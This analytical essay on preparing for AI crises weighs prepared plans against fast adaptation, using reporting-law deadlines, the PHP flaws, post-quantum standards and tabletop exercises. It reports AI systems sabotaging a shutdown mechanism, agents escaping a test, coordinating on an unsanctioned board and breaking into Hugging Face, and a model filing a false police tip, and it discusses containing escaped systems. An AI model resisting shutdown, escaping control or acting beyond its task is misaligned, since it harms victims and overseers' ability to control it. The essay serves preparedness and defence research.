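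The general form of an AI crisis is easier to predict than its details. Nobody knows which software attackers will exploit, but researchers have been describing AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control for years. South Korean officials had only this kind of general knowledge when they prepared for an unfamiliar disease before COVID-19.

The second premise is strongest against detailed scenarios, which rai and NunoSempere distrust because errors accumulate. If a scenario depends on five developments, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, it has a 33 per cent chance of coming true. With ten developments, the chance falls to 11 per cent. A government would be unwise to rely entirely on one such scenario, but it can prepare measures that would help in many of them. In the earlier break-even example, even a plan that seldom fitted was worth having if staff could drop it quickly.

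*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, combines fast adaptation with prepared plans. It calls on the US government to build situational awareness, the ability to change policy quickly and the capacity to respond to incidents. It recommends more money for the government's AI testing centre, better protection for whistleblowers and stronger links between the agencies that would respond. It also includes contingency planning among the ways to change policy quickly, and rejects a wait-and-see approach to many risks because countermeasures take time to develop.

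### Knowing what to look for

Sensing a crisis also requires some idea of what it would look like. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Their seven indicators of a possible loss of control are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift in behaviour. They collected evidence that each already occurs. For example, in one set of experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

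They then defined a scale of warning levels, which in short form runs:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls and harm on a large scale |

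An incident in July 2026 shows how hard this scale would be to apply. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation the evaluator METR published in August, about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The incident's start in a controlled test suggests Level 1, but the victim was a real company and the agents arguably showed several indicators at once, which suggests Level 4. Officials would have to agree on the level before they could use the scale to make decisions.

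The indicators also cover only one form of crisis. If criminals order an AI system to attack a hospital and it obeys, it need not scheme or drift at all. Each form has its own early signs:

| Crisis | Likely first sign | Who sees it first | Useful first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Agents using computers that nobody assigned to them | The developer or a cloud company | Close accounts and cut off computing power |
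| AI-enabled cyberattack | The same break-in at several organisations | Security firms | Fix the software or disconnect it |
| Sudden jump in capabilities | Surprising test results | The developer's staff | Restrict access and guard the model |

This weakens the third premise, at least for sensing. A monitor built for one of the three crises may miss the others, and in all three a company will probably see the first sign before any government does. The premise holds up better for general response capacity, because all three crises call for staff who understand AI, up-to-date contact details, spare money and someone with the authority to act.

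False alarms are another problem. Suppose a crisis begins on 10 days out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these but raises an alarm on 2 per cent of ordinary days. It would give 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. Responders who wait for certainty lose the benefit of the warning, so their first steps have to be worth taking even when the chance of a real crisis is about 4 per cent. Sentinel's forecasters might reduce the false alarms by checking what the software finds, but checking takes time.

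### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

Sensing can also be slow. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

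The 81-day delay did little damage because the police already had a way of setting aside useless tips, which worked without anyone knowing that an AI system had written this one. That is a small point in favour of general response capacity. But after marking the tip as spam, the police had no reason to look into it, so they depended on the company to discover what had happened.

Reporting laws can shorten only part of such a delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A harmless false tip would probably not count as critical under either law. More importantly, both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it happens.

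Suppose a developer takes 70 days to notice a serious incident and then takes as long as the law allows to report it. The government learns of the incident on day 73 under New York's deadline and on day 85 under California's. The stricter deadline saves 12 days, but noticing the incident in half the time would save 35. Better monitoring inside the company would therefore do more than a tighter deadline, though a deadline still matters if the company notices quickly and would rather not report it.

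### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The closest thing to a test of fast response involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Researchers working with AI had found two flaws that let strangers run their own code on a web server. eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) reported the public warning on 20 October, and the maintainers released fixes for four versions of PHP the next day.

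InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes were released. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. These companies had detected the threat, but most website owners could not act on that information until they had a warning and a fix.

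Even then, many were slow because they lacked basic information. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it. An up-to-date list of their software would have answered the first question in minutes. Such a list takes time to compile, but it would help with a flaw in any program, so operators don't need to predict which program will have the next one.

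Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that a working method of attack was online that week and that security agencies told owners to install the fixes or disconnect their systems. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could update them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

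Disconnecting is a good general response because it works before anyone understands the flaw, and the owner can reverse it. It is worth doing when the harm from a break-in, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the harm from disconnecting. If a shop would lose $2,000 by closing its website for a day and $100,000 in a break-in, it should close when the chance of a break-in that day is above 2 per cent. If closing a hospital's records system would do half as much harm as a break-in, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent, so the hospital has more use for a tested way of working without the system.

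By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. The fast response may explain this, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on ordinary websites than people had feared. The case supports speed, but it was easier because the maintainers could write a fix within days. Nobody has a comparable fix ready for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

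### Institutions slower than the systems they face

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that AI systems act faster than people can respond, so at the higher warning levels there may be too little time between detection and containment. Speeding up can still help an institution, even if it remains slower than the AI system. If an escaped system doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours, that number will grow 4,096-fold before a government that needs 72 hours can respond, but only 64-fold if the government needs 36 hours. In reality, growth would slow as the system ran short of money and unprotected computers.

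The government could get the same result by slowing the system down. If cloud companies checked new customers more carefully and the doubling time rose to 12 hours, the slower government would also face 64 computers. Boyd also counted slowing an opponent as a way to get ahead. But customer checks are a form of preparation, since cloud companies could hardly introduce them during a crisis.

Boyd's larger claim, that a faster side throws its opponent into confusion, fits AI crises badly. A sudden jump in capabilities involves no opponent. The PHP flaws attracted many separate attackers, so there was no single opponent to confuse. An AI system that resists shutdown is more like an opponent, but nobody knows whether surprises would slow it as Boyd thought they slow a headquarters. There is still good reason to act quickly in an AI crisis, because doing so limits the damage, as it does in a flood.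 But that reason doesn't depend on Boyd's theory, and it gives no grounds to expect a growing advantage.

Whether the fourth premise, about the next unit of effort, holds depends on what an organisation already has. Operators with no list of their software needed that list more than earlier warnings. In the false-tip case, better detection inside the company would probably have helped most. Sentinel already has forecasters but lacks responders. Its founders estimate that, with full funding, it would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.035 percentage points (range 0.004 to 0.11). They say this may be too optimistic, and they don't estimate what the same money would achieve if spent on plans.

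### AI tools that speed up human decisions

If people are the slow part of the response, AI tools might speed them up. Militaries already use such tools to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American army corps where 20 people using AI matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that speed is the right goal, because a quick decision can still be a poor one. Daniels thought AI would be most useful where representative data is plentiful, as in aircraft maintenance. AI has improved enormously since then, but there is still little data on similar cases when a crisis is the first of its kind. Daniels also cites a 2020 RAND war game in which machines sped up escalation and responded poorly to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

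Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, worries most about orientation. If several AI systems of uneven reliability reinterpret every event, commanders may no longer know what is happening, a condition Raska calls the "digital fog of war". An expert told Raska that analysts direct their systems according to what they have already analysed. Spinney compared this kind of feedback to a microphone beside its own loudspeaker. In a loss of control, the AI tool advising officials may even be a version of the system they are trying to contain. They would need some information that no AI system had filtered, such as an engineer's own reading of a data centre's power meter.

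White (2026), of the US Army War College, notes that some automated defences already predict where a missile will be and fire without waiting for a human decision. White fears that more of warfare will work this way, with systems acting as soon as their confidence passes a preset threshold, and that two such systems could start a war between their countries within seconds. White's example of runaway automation is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped to cut the value of shares by roughly a trillion dollars in minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic rule halted trading in an important futures market for five seconds.

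White wants commanders to set the limits beforehand. They could demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis, make restraint the default response, and have staff reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan at random intervals. So the faster a machine acts, the more of the decision people have to make in advance, and a commander who relies on such a machine is still relying on a plan.

With slower systems, a person decides whether to accept the machine's advice. That person may rely on the machine too much (*automation bias*) or reject advice that deserves trust (*algorithm aversion*). In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from the ship's own combat system, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion.

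They tested for both errors in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

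| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong, adjusted for skill and background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which suggests that they considered how much trust it deserved. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it. The public's practice scores were barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason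 to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference in skill.

The figures for aversion are less informative than they look. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds included AI advice, so there were roughly 524 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If so, many of the cadets who "did not switch" had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

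The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. For early warning, these errors matter more than following bad advice. In the earlier example, the monitor missed one crisis in ten, and officials who relied on it might not notice the missed crisis until the damage reached them.

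## The case for plans prepared before an AI crisis

Officials who learn of a crisis late can respond quickly only with what they already have. If a government hears on Monday that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, it can't pass a law by Tuesday that lets it close the data centres where the system is running. The case for planning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some responses take longer to create than a crisis allows.
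2. Some responses work only if several governments, agencies or companies act together, and they can't negotiate how to do so in the middle of a crisis.
3. People under pressure argue about what is happening, and this delays the response.
4. The authority to act, the triggers for acting and drafts of the measures therefore have to exist beforehand.

South Korea's emergency clauses for test kits illustrate the first premise. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect AI to produce harder cases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that companies with early access warned it could endanger critical infrastructure. Software makers such as Mozilla used a private version to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them, and a few weeks' head start may have been all they needed. Defenders would need a much longer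 head start against a model that helped people make biological weapons, because vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens take far longer to build. Some decisions also can't be reversed. For example, once a developer releases an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, nobody can recall the copies.

### Encryption standards that were ready

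Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not consider this an immediate threat to the public, and a replacement already existed. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked cryptographers for methods that would withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the older cryptography. It published its first three *post-quantum standards* in August 2024. These standards rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them.

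If NIST had started in December 2026 and taken as long, it would have published the first standards in about August 2034. It could have moved faster, but it spent much of that time letting experts try to break the candidates. In 2022, more than five years into the process, researchers broke two still under consideration, one in a weekend on a laptop and the other in about an hour on a single processor core. A government that chose a method in a few weeks might have chosen one of those two.

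The standards also made it easier for companies to act together. A browser and a website can exchange encrypted messages only if both use the same method. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to move to the NIST standards as soon as possible. If each had backed its own method, 28 pairs of companies would have had to make their systems compatible.

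But a standard still has to be adopted. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), the companies are also restricting access to the cryptographic research, which should give others more time to move. Moving will not protect messages that somebody has already copied and may be able to decrypt later.

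NIST's preparations for quantum computers also provided a defence against AI. Like the drafters of South Korea's clauses, NIST did not have to predict the exact threat. The case is therefore good evidence for measures that take a long time to prepare and help in many situations, but much weaker evidence for detailed scenarios. NIST was also somewhat lucky, since the AI models could have found weaknesses in the new methods instead. It had allowed for that possibility by basing one of its three standards on different mathematics from the other two.

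### Officials debating what they face

Researchers have studied the third premise through *tabletop exercises*, discussions in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which the American research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, in two-hour sessions that required no preparation.

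In the first half, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

Until they knew this, what the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

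| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI system | Work with China at once to lock down networks |
| Unknown | Protect critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolate data centres that may be compromised |

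A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was behind the attacks could have ruled out the right response. The players wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly, and they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible.

The players had three main requests: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. Only the last is a deliberate plan. Supporters of adaptation can fairly claim the other two, since rapid analysis is a form of sensing and robust infrastructure is useful in many emergencies. But officials couldn't create any of the three during the crisis. For example, players in every session wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could. It would need to know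 which machines were in use and who made them. Some players thought the machines would need physical off switches, in case an attacker already controlled the software. Manufacturers would have to install those before sale.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model backed by the ministers' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what it was instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks, and found international negotiations too slow to help.

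Like the Nifty Nugget mobilisation exercise, these sessions are good at exposing gaps, even if their scenarios are far-fetched. They are much weaker evidence that a plan would help, because RAND did not compare players with and without one. Smith and colleagues had also set out to learn which playbooks officials would need, so the players' requests for playbooks are unsurprising.

The players in "Robot Insurgency" may not have behaved as real officials would. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one session, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. Real officials would have their own staff to consult and much more to lose.

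Smith and colleagues may give future players ready-made playbooks to criticise. A stronger test would be to give playbooks to a random half of the groups and compare how quickly and how well each group decides. A few groups should receive a playbook for a different crisis, to see how long they take to notice that it doesn't fit.

### From a test result to an action

An agreed threshold is the "if" in an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a certain precaution if an AI model turns out to have a certain capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) credits the general form to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued that people could agree on such promises even if they disagreed about how soon the danger would come. AI companies put these commitments into *frontier safety policies*,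 which list dangerous capabilities, tests for them and the safeguards each would require. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and Zhang and colleagues want China to make these policies compulsory.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how detection, trigger, authority and action connect. Detection came from tests of whether the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The trigger was a capability threshold in the company's policy, and Anthropic acted because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached it. The company had the authority to act because it controlled the model, and its policy already set out what it had to do if a model reached the threshold. The action was stronger protection against theft of the model and against *jailbreaks*, ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Without the threshold, the same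 test results could have led to an argument like the one in RAND's European sessions.

The trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and new versions gain 5 points a month. The company tests every 3 months, takes 1 month to decide what to do and needs 2 months to install safeguards. If a model passes the trigger just after a test, 6 months go by before the safeguards are ready, and by then the score has risen by 30. The trigger can therefore be no higher than 30:

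| Situation | Longest delay | Points gained in that time | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6 months | 30 | 30 |
| The company has agreed in advance what to do | 5 months | 25 | 35 |
| It has also begun to test every month | 3 months | 15 | 45 |
| Basic example, but models improve twice as fast | 6 months | 60 | 0 |

Planning the decision and testing more often both let the company wait longer before acting. In the last row, it has to install the safeguards before it sees any warning.

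These promises depend on the companies' willingness to keep them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues count eight that have not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind the others. The California and New York laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents also require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

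### Who may shut down what

An if-then commitment mostly applies before anything has gone wrong. Once an AI system has escaped, officials need to know who may shut down what. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies, agree on triggers, hold regular drills and settle which agency does what. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that there was still no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers rehearse raising the alarm and prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system. But it warned that containment may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources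 before anyone notices.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches measures to types of incident. In an *adversarial* incident, an AI system deliberately resists human control. An *accidental* one might involve many AI agents that interact too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers* for accidents, automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall sharply. Against an adversary, officials should authorise each harsher step deliberately and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes of severity:

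| Class | If the system resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor it more closely and isolate it | Automatic off switches and points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Cut networks and deny it computing power | Emergency shutdowns and limits on computing power |
| 2 | Shut down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

Class 2 measures could harm billions of people by interrupting water, food and medical care, so Gruetzemacher would use them only to prevent something worse and generally doubts that they should be triggered automatically. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the country could get through it, which is a reason to invest beforehand in food supplies and backup power. Officials would also have to remove the AI system before restoring services, because a copy hidden on people's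 own devices might otherwise start up again.

The framework does not cover detection or verification, although officials would have to tell an adversary from an accident before they could choose a column. If they mistook an adversary for an accident, they might reset the circuit-breaker and let the adversary out.

Measures that cross borders usually need agreement between governments. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis creates the political will. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigeration gases that warm the climate. A US-led draft had been ready for years. The draft probably saved time once governments wanted a deal, but it didn't create the political will, and governments didn't have to adopt it within days. Chatham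 House also proposes domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger is met, subject to limits set by the courts.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act without a plan. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

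The government has not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely used export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to keep advanced chips from China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the power is familiar but the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

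The government therefore seems to have had usable authority, but the other links were weak. The detection was disputed. Amazon had reportedly shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it as making a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The two sides had no agreed threshold for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

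Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem, because they restrict foreigners' access and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included people the company needed to fix the flaw. It also cut off allied governments, many of which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

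The government had prepared a little. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release. But PYMNTS reports that the White House imposed the export controls before putting that order into practice. An earlier rule would have added *model weights*, the numbers that make up a model, to the list of controlled exports. The government rescinded it in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review notes, 13 months before it wanted to control a model. That rule might not have helped much, because people who use a model over the internet never receive its weights.

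The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing models. The two sides thus agreed to develop a procedure after the emergency in which they had needed one. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

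Supporters of adaptation can point out that a general power, written for other purposes, worked within hours. A prepared plan could hardly have produced the order faster, but it could have made the order more precise, for example by restricting only the risky uses, and set out what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. It is unknown whether the order prevented any harm, because the two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

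### Wrong measures, old plans and a missing barge

A trigger can start the wrong action. In the second half of the European exercise, a competitor released an open-weight model as capable as FlowGPT, with few safeguards. A plan to make FlowGPT's developer restrict access would not have helped against that model. In "Robot Insurgency", a plan to treat any large cyberattack as an act of war could have turned China into an enemy just when the United States needed its help.

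Planners can reduce this risk by dividing a plan into parts with separate triggers. Officials might isolate an infected data centre as soon as they detect the infection, but act against a foreign country only after tracing the attack to it. Chatham House similarly wants draft agreements to be modular, so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis. The parts can still conflict, as they did in the hospital's menu of responses. Cutting networks to contain an AI system may also cut the lines officials use to coordinate. They would need a separate, secure way to communicate, as players in one of the American sessions pointed out.

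Plans also go out of date, and AI changes faster than most things governments plan for. In the test-score example, a trigger of 30 was safe until models began to improve twice as fast. Institutions change too. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute could regularly interview developers' staff, but in 2025 the government renamed the institute and changed its mission.

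One remedy is to give plans an expiry date, so that somebody has to check them before renewing them. This suits test thresholds and contact lists, but it is risky for legal powers. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. A compulsory review instead of an expiry date would be safer for such a law, because it would stay in force if the review came late.

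The most serious objection is that a plan may reassure people without preparing them. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). One of his cases was the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The oil companies had promised in their plan that equipment would reach a spill within five hours. It took more than twelve, because the barge meant to carry it was empty and under repair.

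Rehearsal is the usual answer, and it need not take much time. A two-hour session for 15 officials takes 30 working hours, so four a year take 120, plus the organisers' work. The organisers should sometimes choose a crisis that the plan doesn't fit, or the officials will learn only to trust it. Some rehearsals also have to use the real equipment. Officials could have talked through the Alaskan plan without noticing the problem that an order to launch the barge would have exposed at once.
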